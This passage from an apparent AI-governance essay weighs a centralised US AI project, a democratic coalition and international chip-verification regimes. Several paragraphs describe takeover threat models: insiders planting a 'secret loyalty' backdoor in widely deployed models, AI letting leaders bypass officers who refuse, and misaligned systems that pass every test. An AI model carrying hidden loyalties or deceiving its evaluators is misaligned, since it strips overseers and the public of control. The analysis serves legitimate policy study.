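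The dispute matters even more for trustworthiness. Mass surveillance and weapons that need no human operator are among the tools a would-be dictator would most want, and an outside company was able to refuse them publicly. OpenAI's agreement shows the limits of this protection, since a government can look for another supplier. But a merged project would have no separate company that could refuse. Its researchers could still object, but they would be objecting to their own employer, probably about classified work.

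### What alarm can and cannot supply

Aschenbrenner expects fear to make Washington close most of these gaps, acting late and clumsily but then with enormous force. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues directly against this idea, although it is about the US–Chinese deal in *AI 2040* and not a national project. Friedman argues that a government may be excellent at one task and hopeless at another, so *state capacity*, its ability to carry out a particular task, is not a general reserve it can unlock once it is frightened enough.

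China, for example, is good at directing companies and mobilising industry but badly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure about its military. The United States has stronger courts, capital markets and private expertise, but is much less able to direct companies and construction quickly. Private firms own its laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, judges settle property disputes, and individual states influence where power stations can be built. Friedman thinks *AI 2040* assumes, without saying so, that each country has the other's strengths. Aschenbrenner's project makes a similar assumption about the United States, because it needs a government that can command industry as China's does while its own courts and legislature still restrain it.

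Covid is a good test because Aschenbrenner uses it as his example. Alarm released money within weeks. It also produced vaccines in under a year, largely because companies already had the scientists and the government paid them to move fast. But the country had no working testing system in the first weeks, when it most needed one, because the first kits from the federal disease agency were faulty. Fear seems to work well when competent people are waiting only for money or permission, but badly when there aren't enough people with years of practice.

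By that standard, a frightened government could probably pay for a national project and might get the legal authority. It could take over the companies' researchers, who know how to train models. But it couldn't, in a few weeks, assemble a group of officials who know enough to tell those researchers that their safety argument is wrong. Outside evaluators could provide some of that knowledge, but they have no legal authority or power of enforcement, as Friedman points out about the evaluators in *AI 2040*. Somebody in government would still have to understand their warning and be willing to act on it.

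Friedman's argument suggests which parts of a project to build before the alarm, though it doesn't show that the project must fail. The early parts are fairly cheap. Even at the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, CAISSI would cost less than a thousandth of a project on the scale of Apollo.

### Fewer people able to expose abuse

A project with excellent staff could still serve the wrong people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would change if all frontier AI development in the West moved into one organisation. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) They worry most about the concentration of power, which they expect this move to increase in several ways.

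The most direct effect of merging AI companies into a national project is that they stop being rivals. Competing companies have experts who can examine each other's models, and a commercial reason to publish anything alarming they find. After a merger, those experts all work for the same organisation. Journalists and academics might still look for abuse, but they would have trouble recognising it without comparable models or computing power.

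Competition also usually gives the public access to models fairly close to the frontier, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to one that doesn't. A single project would not have this reason to share. Its leaders could use the strongest system to plan and negotiate while everyone else, including Congress and the courts, had a much weaker one.

The project and the government would also become harder to tell apart. As Forethought notes, there is only one president, who can work much more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain the government's resources, and there would be one fewer centre of power able to resist the government.

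### How a small group could seize power

Aschenbrenner trusts the government with superintelligence partly because anyone planning a coup needs help from many people, any of whom may refuse. He says the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have checked American power for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

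But very capable AI would weaken that protection. Situational Awareness warns in a footnote that the head of an AI company might carry out a coup without the employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a government project. If AI systems write the orders, run the logistics and fly the drones, a general's refusal matters less because the leader can bypass the general. The old institutions might still object, but they would have fewer people in a position to act on the objection.

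A leader could get the systems to break the law without openly ordering them to. Someone with enough control over training could give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it behaves normally until that person needs its help. If a few insiders did this to one model, and the government then used copies of it in the army, the police and the tax office, all three would appear to work as usual until the copies began obeying the insiders at the same moment. Finding such a loyalty in advance takes expertise and close access to the model, and fewer independent people would have both in a single project.

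Companies could do this too. Aschenbrenner's fear of chief executives with private armies of AI is reasonable, and he is right that many of their employees have had far too much unsupervised access to dangerous systems. But that danger doesn't settle who should get the power. If there is only one developer, a conspirator has to deceive or control only that organisation, whereas if there are several, the conspirator must also worry that another developer's AI is good enough to detect or resist the plot.

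Some scenarios deal with this problem by assuming that the people in charge behave well. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a committee of government officials and company executives oversees the leading American project. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee listens to worried researchers, brings in outside experts and slows the work enough to make the AI safe. Its members then control an obedient superintelligence and could use it to keep power permanently, but they don't. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they aren't confident a real committee would behave so well.

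The committee in that ending fills two missing roles, since it is competent enough to recognise danger in time and decent enough to give up its advantage afterwards. The story depends on both qualities but explains the first much more fully than the second. Like *AI 2040* with its wise American government, it describes what good leaders would do but explains very little about how such people would come to be in charge.

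### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is wise, but proposes seven safety features for one. Several concern how problems get reported. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount or saw a dangerous capability from an agreed list. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, to give leaders time to think.

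The extra triggers matter because a fixed reporting schedule may be too slow. Aschenbrenner expects AI to produce a decade of progress in one year. At that speed, a quarterly report would cover two and a half years of ordinary research.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send critical warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is an encouraging example of a government quickly improving a specific capacity, though delivering a message is much easier than getting a president to act on it.

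Other features would restrain the project's leaders. The table combines the most important of these with two from Forethought, and adds an obvious weakness of each.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A board of technical experts with legal power from Congress | Approve or refuse the training of new models and wider permissions for existing ones | A president replaces the experts with loyalists |
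| A pause that either staff or leaders can start | Stop dangerous work quickly | AI does most of the work, and few staff remain who understand it |
| A protected channel for dissent | Get an anonymous objection resolved, with someone else speaking for the objector | In a small, secret team, colleagues guess who objected |
| Risk monitors separate from the developers | Estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage | The same person appoints both groups |
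| Companies that adapt and sell the project's models | Give the public access to nearly the best AI | The project withdraws access when it no longer needs customers |
| Limits on the project's right to lobby, advertise or invest in media | Keep it out of politics | Officials who share its aims do the lobbying |

On paper, a board with binding authority is the strongest of these, because Congress would give its members the right to refuse a training run even if the project's director wanted it. But CAISSI's recent history shows how a body can lose independence without any change in the law. The centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please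 the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it influence and money, and both could happen.

Forethought identifies a weakness in all such arrangements. A company with competitors has to share its technology and satisfy customers to survive, whereas a monopoly shares only because a rule requires it, and rules are easier to remove than competitors. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances, and say they have seen no convincing plan.

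This suggests testing any proposed safeguard by asking whether it would still work if the project's leader wanted to get rid of it. Most of the safeguards in the table would help an honest leader avoid mistakes, which is very valuable, but fewer would restrain a dishonest leader. The ones that might do so put real power outside the project before it becomes strong, for example by letting other companies keep models nearly as good as the project's own.

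### The case for one project

The best argument for centralising is that it would give the leading developer more time for safety work. In the earlier example, a company is one month ahead of its closest American rival. If the two merged, they would have up to eight months instead of one. The merged project could use that time without negotiating with competitors or worrying about competition law.

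A single project might also be easier to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that fewer developers would have to coordinate a halt, and that a project that lost faith in its strategy could switch to building the technology to enforce a halt worldwide. The paper also warns that this might require powerful people to give up their power.

Defenders can also point out that the American government built an atomic bomb within a few years under wartime pressure, and later put people on the Moon under pressure from the Cold War. Neither project started with the organisation it needed. The Manhattan Project began particularly badly, with a committee that took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. If that start could lead to Los Alamos, CAISI's present budget proves little about what the government could do later.

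The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are strong evidence that governments can sometimes organise large technical work at speed. They are weaker evidence about AI, because it was obvious whether a bomb had worked or astronauts had returned safely, whereas a misaligned system might pass every test and appear to work. The Manhattan Project is also a poor example of willingness to stop. Fear of a German bomb was a main reason for starting it, but when it became clear in 1944 that Germany wouldn't have one, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left and almost everyone else kept working.

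The gain in time might also be smaller than eight months. China could respond to an American merger by merging its own developers, or by trying harder to steal or sabotage the project's work. Bureaucracy could slow the Americans down. And a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically awkward to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought therefore considers the effect on the US–Chinese race unclear. It is also unsure about the effect on the security of model weights, since a single project would be easier to protect but more tempting to attack.

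Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete. Separate companies sometimes compete to look safer, and regulation could restrain them without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson also don't accept Aschenbrenner's view that a government takeover is inevitable. The government could instead get deeply involved through contracts and partnerships with several companies. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but the market can still support at least two if the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it.

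Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", because it concentrates power. They hold this view loosely, but insist more firmly that the answer is very unclear and that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if regulation fails to restrain the companies, or if China is unable to speed up much. They also think the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many researchers believe. Someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept more risk of tyranny in return for more time.

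Forethought expects the number of projects to matter less than how well they are designed. A good single project might only train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. A good arrangement with several projects might require each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both depend on the US government doing its part well. If it can't regulate several companies, it probably can't run a single project well either, so supporters and opponents of centralising have the same reason to want better officials in Washington.

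## A bloc of democracies that acts together

The safeguards most likely to survive a dishonest leader put real power outside a national AI project, and allied governments could hold some of that power. If the project needed these governments' equipment, money and consent, its leaders couldn't do as they pleased. A bloc of democracies could also create time for safety work. Its members could hold all their companies to the same pace, so that none would gain by racing the others, and deny advanced chips to countries that refused to slow down.

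### Amodei's coalition

Amodei proposed such a bloc in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 and called it an "entente". The democracies would secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting clear lead, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, much as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing with a stronger bloc.

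Under this plan, outsiders have to place a lot of trust in the bloc. The bloc is already dominant when it makes its offer, and a country that gives up competing has no way to hold the bloc to its word.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps the goal of predominance but expresses more worry about the bloc's own members. Among the actors who might use AI to seize power, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with strong AI second, ahead of AI companies. Amodei fears that a democratic government could use AI to get around the safeguards against turning its army on its citizens, and adds that some democracies are already losing those safeguards. Amodei therefore argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda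 at home. Amodei's five defences against autocracy don't include the offer to share AI's benefits.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and cooperate on unemployment. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country that met its standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

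Those last two conditions are hard to combine. Amodei doesn't say who would decide that a member had broken the ban on repression. The other members could cut off a small member's chips, but they could hardly do that to the United States, whose companies design the best chips and train the best models.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building uncontrollable AI, thinks the entente is against America's own security interests. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a bloc that wins the race to build it loses control along with everyone else. This objection is strongest against the 2024 version of the entente, which relied on building quickly. By September 2026, Amodei also wanted companies in the bloc's democracies to slow down together.

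Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A closed group can't easily check what happens outside it, and countries that had no part in writing its rules have less reason to obey them. Ryan notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. Amodei hopes these countries will join, but they would be joining an organisation that others had designed.

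### A draft treaty and its votes

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a much more exact design in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. Several governments would own one project and agree to ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill hopes this monopoly would let the project slow down, or pause for a few months at a time, while AI was improving fastest. He bases the design on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

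There would be nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though its factories make most of the best chips. Both Taiwan and China could invest later.

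Votes would follow ownership, which the draft treaty divides like this:

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, and companies without voting rights | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and how to amend the treaty. The United States and the other eight founders would together hold 67% of the shares, just enough to pass a major decision if every share carried a vote.

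Some shares would not carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take the major decisions alone as well. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The draft doesn't specify how to count votes in these cases.

MacAskill's summary of the plan would solve the problem by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. Washington would then have to persuade at least five of the other eight. But the draft treaty omits this rule, along with two physical safeguards in the summary: switches that would let every founder's leaders shut down the data centres, and encrypted model weights that the founders would hold in separate parts. MacAskill suspects that Washington might refuse such a strong check and mentions a milder one, in which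 each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. For an ally that wants to limit American power, the omitted clauses matter far more than a slightly larger share of the votes.

The draft's limit on training outside the project also needs revision. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that, so the limit would not have covered them. The project could lower the limit, but it would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

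MacAskill presents all this as work in progress. He hopes a detailed design will be ready if some event suddenly makes governments want one. He tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to solve alignment.

### Five things the bloc must be able to do

Amodei and MacAskill want different institutions, but both need allies who can do the following:

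- Agree on which chips and chipmaking machines to keep from rivals, and enforce the agreement when their own companies lose sales.
- Share models and secrets without letting them leak.
- Accept American leadership, or limit it in a way that Washington will tolerate.
- Hold together when one member could gain by leaving.
- Remain democratic, including the strongest member.

Sharing a model makes it harder to secure because a thief can choose the weakest member. Suppose nine governments each hold a full copy and each has a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. MacAskill's plan to divide the weights would help a great deal, but only while the model is in storage. With a technique called secret sharing, the founders could split the key to an encrypted model so that any six of the nine parts would unlock it, while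 five would reveal nothing. To run the model, somebody has to assemble all of it in a data centre, where a thief could try to copy it.

A numerical example shows why it is difficult for a bloc to hold together. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan, which both make essential chipmaking equipment, jointly demand a say over American AI in return for continued supplies. Washington instead offers each a private deal, with early access to the best models but no say in how those models are built. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the two countries, with the Dutch score first.

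| | Japan holds out | Japan takes its own deal |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands holds out | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| The Netherlands takes its own deal | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Japan holds out, the Netherlands gets 8 by taking the private deal and 6 by holding out too. If Japan takes its own deal, the Netherlands gets 3 by doing the same and 1 by holding out. So the Netherlands does better with a private deal whatever Japan does, and Japan is in the same position. Both take one and get 3, though each would have got 6 if both had held out. This happens even if they don't dislike or misunderstand each other.

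The bloc could prevent this by penalizing members that desert. In this example, a penalty worth more than 2 points would make loyalty the better choice in every case. But someone has to impose the penalty, and punishing a deserter usually harms the other members too. The United States would be even harder to punish, and it might have the most to gain from leaving once its own AI was strong enough that it no longer needed allies.

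### Allies in 2026

The United States does lead a large group of countries that cooperate on the supply of AI technology. The State Department launched the group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure minerals, energy, chips and computing infrastructure. It began with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). At least seven of the nine countries MacAskill proposes as founders of a democratic bloc have joined.

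But Pax Silica isn't a bloc of democracies. Qatar, a monarchy, became the eighth signatory in January, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It also can't compel anyone. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in June that the declaration is a political statement without legal force. The article appeared in the Chinese state-run Global Times, which has an interest in Western divisions, but it relays reports from the Financial Times and the broadcaster Euronews. According to those reports, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined that month, while France complained of an attempt to "colonize Europe".

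Pax Silica was supposed to give trusted partners access to every layer of American AI technology, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that Washington had not attached any licensing requirements. But according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models while European governments were joining Pax Silica. The administration lifted those export controls on June 30, but the Commerce Department can reimpose them. On July 1, the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos and had to use an OpenAI model for cybersecurity instead.

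Washington had an understandable reason for caution, since Mythos can find software flaws that attackers could exploit. But the way Washington made the decision is more worrying for the bloc than the decision itself. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners should help set such controls, rather than having "something that gets imposed". The EU has sent a delegation to plan a technology dialogue with Washington, but its spokesperson ruled out negotiating over European legislation. Amodei's coalition needs coordinated safety rules, which would probably require both sides to negotiate over legislation.

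The allies also quarrel over matters unrelated to AI. In January 2026, President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. The eight included Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which would all be founders of MacAskill's project. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A government that has just faced such a threat will not want to sign away its leverage.

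Public trust had fallen before the Greenland dispute. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Canadians in the spring of 2025, more than half named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and more than half also named it as their most important ally. These answers are consistent, because a country that depends so heavily on a neighbour has most to fear from it. They also suggest that an ally with little trust in the United States may still cooperate with it while looking for ways to depend on it less.

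In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and Canada has set aside up to C$2 billion for its own computing power. Anthropic alone raised about three times the combined amount in its public offering. The European and Canadian funding can reduce dependence on American data centres, but it won't be enough to compete at the frontier of AI development. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that many governments plan to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can, and "build around what we can't".

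The bloc's last requirement, that its members remain democratic, depends most on the United States. When the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, it threatened to give the company a label that the US government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, as the American foreign policy think tank CFR pointed out. One dispute doesn't make a country undemocratic, and Anthropic was free to sue. But the US government, which would lead the coalition, objected to limits close to those that Amodei wants every member to accept.

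### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, which is also a monarchy, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI.

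US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Some of the promises are substantial. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use, when outsiders usually see least. Governments promise whistleblowers a safe way to report systemic risks. Both plan to publish evaluation results in a common format so that people can compare them.

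But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline it. On serious incidents, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification, a word missing from the Canadian text, among the urgent matters, but nobody has the job of doing it. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth.

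American companies can sign a promise about their own models without their government, but they can't commit the government to share chips, admit foreign inspectors or stop a company that breaks its promise. A coalition that wants those things must either include the American government or have a way to pressure it.

### Middle powers without Washington

*Middle powers* are countries such as Canada, Japan, France and Germany, which are rich and capable but individually much weaker than the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them at Davos in January 2026 to act together, arguing that a country is in a weak position when it bargains alone with a much stronger one. The scores for the Netherlands and Japan support his argument.

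Chip equipment probably gives these democracies their most leverage. MacAskill suggests that the countries in the supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or ASML's machines from the United States, or to supply China instead. They could also bar their citizens from working on American AI projects. Forethought's paper concedes that many of these steps are very unlikely today, but argues that governments might behave very differently if they thought they were about to lose all power over their future.

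Withholding chipmaking machines would work slowly, because chip factories already have the ones they use now. It would mainly limit how much they could expand production in later years. It would hurt Taiwan, where the most advanced factories are, before it hurt anyone in California. Washington could also retaliate quickly, since ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego. Because each side could stop the other's production, the allies have equally strong reasons to threaten a cut-off and to avoid carrying it out.

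Markets and law offer gentler pressure. American developers want European customers, and the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company would rather allow an inspection than lose that much. But the law has little power over a model that a company uses only for its own research, and that model may be the most dangerous one. Europe also gains little by threatening to refuse American models when the US government is keeping the best ones from Europeans.

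The middle powers could also build their own frontier developer, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". France, Germany, Spain and Britain created Airbus partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners, and it now has most of the market, though it took about thirty years to overtake Boeing. Even if the new developer succeeded quickly, it would have a drawback for safety if it wouldn't slow down when the leader did. MacAskill also lists threats to race with fewer precautions or to sell model weights to China, but carrying out these threats would endanger the countries that made them.

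Pressure like this seems better suited to modest demands. MacAskill argues that threats need not be very credible if they ask for little, and the United States would keep most control under the draft treaty. The middle powers probably couldn't force Washington to share command of a national project. They might get early warning of dangerous models, places for their experts on evaluation teams, or access for inspectors, especially if some American officials wanted the same things.

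The democracies would first have to agree with one another. On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later France was leading an appeal of its own. Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica over French objections. Many of these governments also rely on American troops or intelligence for their defence, which Washington could offer or withdraw in a private deal with each of them.

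### Alliances that survived their quarrels

Defenders of the bloc can point to worse disputes among democracies. In 1956 the United States put pressure on the pound to make Britain abandon the invasion of Egypt it had launched with France, and in 1966 France left NATO's military command. NATO still outlasted the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994, Western countries also coordinated their restrictions on selling technology to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee with no treaty behind it. So Pax Silica's lack of legal force need not prevent it from working.

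CoCom's record also shows how much one leak can matter. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company and a Norwegian one secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for machining quieter submarine propellers. The alliance could survive that because no single sale decided the Cold War, but a bloc that depends on keeping one model or method secret might not recover from a leak.

Alliances hold together largely because their members expect to need one another again. The example of the Netherlands and Japan can include this. Suppose that the two face the same choice repeatedly, and that after any desertion both take private deals from then on. A loyal country gets 6 each time. A deserter gets 8 once and 3 each time afterwards. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, loyalty pays when

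6 ÷ (1 − *p*) > 8 + 3*p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 0.4. NATO's members could expect to go on dealing with one another for decades, so *p* was close to 1 and even a serious quarrel was worth patching up. But people who expect superintelligence soon, as Amodei does, also tend to expect that whoever controls it may never need allies again. If a government believes that, *p* is low for the choice that matters most, and a long record of loyalty is poor evidence about what it will do next.

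The atomic bomb is the closest precedent. British scientists helped start the work that became the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would cooperate on the bomb. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. The British built their own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained American cooperation in 1958. The alliance survived throughout, and NATO was founded in those years. But Britain had relied on a promise and had nothing that Washington still needed once the bomb worked. Allies joining an AI project would be in a stronger position if they hosted half the data centres and controlled the shutdown switches before the project began to train its most powerful model.

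## An international body that can inspect and forbid

A bloc of democracies could slow its own companies, but Chinese developers could carry on. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lasting slowdown therefore needs a body that can inspect data centres anywhere in the world and forbid some of the work done there.

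MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* are two of the most detailed designs for such a body. Both start with the American and Chinese governments, assume that neither trusts the other, and control AI by controlling the chips it runs on. MIRI's agreement would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary, while *AI 2040* would let it improve slowly under supervision.

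### MIRI's halt

The draft limits how many operations, or individual calculations, a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations, to improve a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

An Executive Council would decide policy. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either government. Before anyone started a run in the middle band, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would have to be on site and approve it in writing. They would also check that it used only techniques from an approved list.

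Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and house it in a facility open to inspection. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but some small clusters would have to move into bigger buildings.

The 16-chip limit is meant to make illegal training very slow. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where approval is required, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is banned. Somebody with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore skip the approval process fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

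Better algorithms weaken such limits because they let developers do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, below the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 achieve what would have taken more than 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the figure is about 11 × 10²⁴. At either rate, a run just under the ceiling could now produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3, so the draft's numbers are already out of date.

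For this reason the draft also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a researcher can have an important idea without a data centre, and interviewing tens of thousands of people about their ideas would be a large and unpleasant job.

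MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They therefore describe governments starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then taking on heavier obligations as their concern grows. Because existing governments could take these first steps, the draft is at least partly a proposal for creating the missing body.

### AI 2040's slowdown

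In *AI 2040*, an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Companies and governments declare their chips, all new training stops for a time, and most other countries join within the year. The scenario calls this group of states the Consortium. In 2030 it lets training resume under four principles, which Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises:

- slow down whenever confidence in safety requires it;
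- make almost all AI research public, while keeping customers' use of AI private;
- let companies in many countries reach the frontier;
- keep progress reversible.

AI then improves until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. The Consortium pauses there to work on alignment.

Each government in the Consortium regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. Governments can check whether the others are regulating properly because the research is public and foreign inspectors have access to the data centres. The members also agree to divide the world's computing power, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

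The threat of "mutually assured compute destruction" holds the deal together. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side's newest chips are within its rival's reach. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to prevent the seizure. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Neither side can then race ahead with the chips it acquired during the deal. In a shorter summary published in September 2026, the team asks for self-destruct switches on data centres, which would serve the same purpose.

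| | MIRI's draft | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | National regulators, within limits that the Consortium's members bargain over |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, the technical body and each side's spies | Each side's inspectors, plus anyone who reads the published research |
| Who enforces | Member states, through sanctions and visa bans at first and by disrupting a project if necessary | Each government at home; between governments, the threat to destroy data centres |

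In both designs, the "international body" is mostly two national governments watching each other. This avoids having to build a powerful new organisation, but it leaves the plan with all the weaknesses of those two governments.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors first have to confirm that the declared chips are where their owners say they are. They can compare each country's declaration with manufacturers' sales records, then visit the buildings and count the chips. This is laborious but needs no new technology.

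Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Both plans would stop new training but let people keep using existing models, at least at first, and the same chips can do either. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless and dangerous uses can be difficult to tell apart. One reason is that developers now do much of their training by having a model generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

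The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies mainly on *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Guards and inspectors make sure the taps are wired correctly and nobody bypasses them. The operator reports what work the chips were doing, and the inspectors re-run some of it on separate machines to check whether the results match the recorded data. Those machines have no outside connection, so the inspectors can't take the company's secrets with them. The design doesn't require the operator and the inspectors to trust each other's chips.

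Inspectors need to re-run only a random sample of a data centre's recorded work. Suppose a government secretly devotes 1% of that work to forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 pieces at random, the chance that all 300 are permitted work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the violation. This works only if the record is complete, because a government that could hide the forbidden work from the taps that produce the record would pass every check.

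Taps are one of six verification methods that Baker, Kulp and Marks describe in a 2025 study. Two others are also technical: security features inside chips, and sensors that measure things like a chip's power use. The remaining three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Each method could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people would probably be weakest where they are most needed, in a country whose citizens are afraid to talk to foreigners.

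### Finding the chips nobody declared

A government could pass every inspection while running a secret project somewhere else. No inspector can prove that a hidden data centre doesn't exist, so the question is how large one could be before somebody found it.

Scher and colleagues think that a data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one a tenth as large. To find anything smaller, the agencies would depend on sales records, technicians' testimony and help from the local police. Police help is useful when a company is hiding chips from its government, but not when the government is hiding them.

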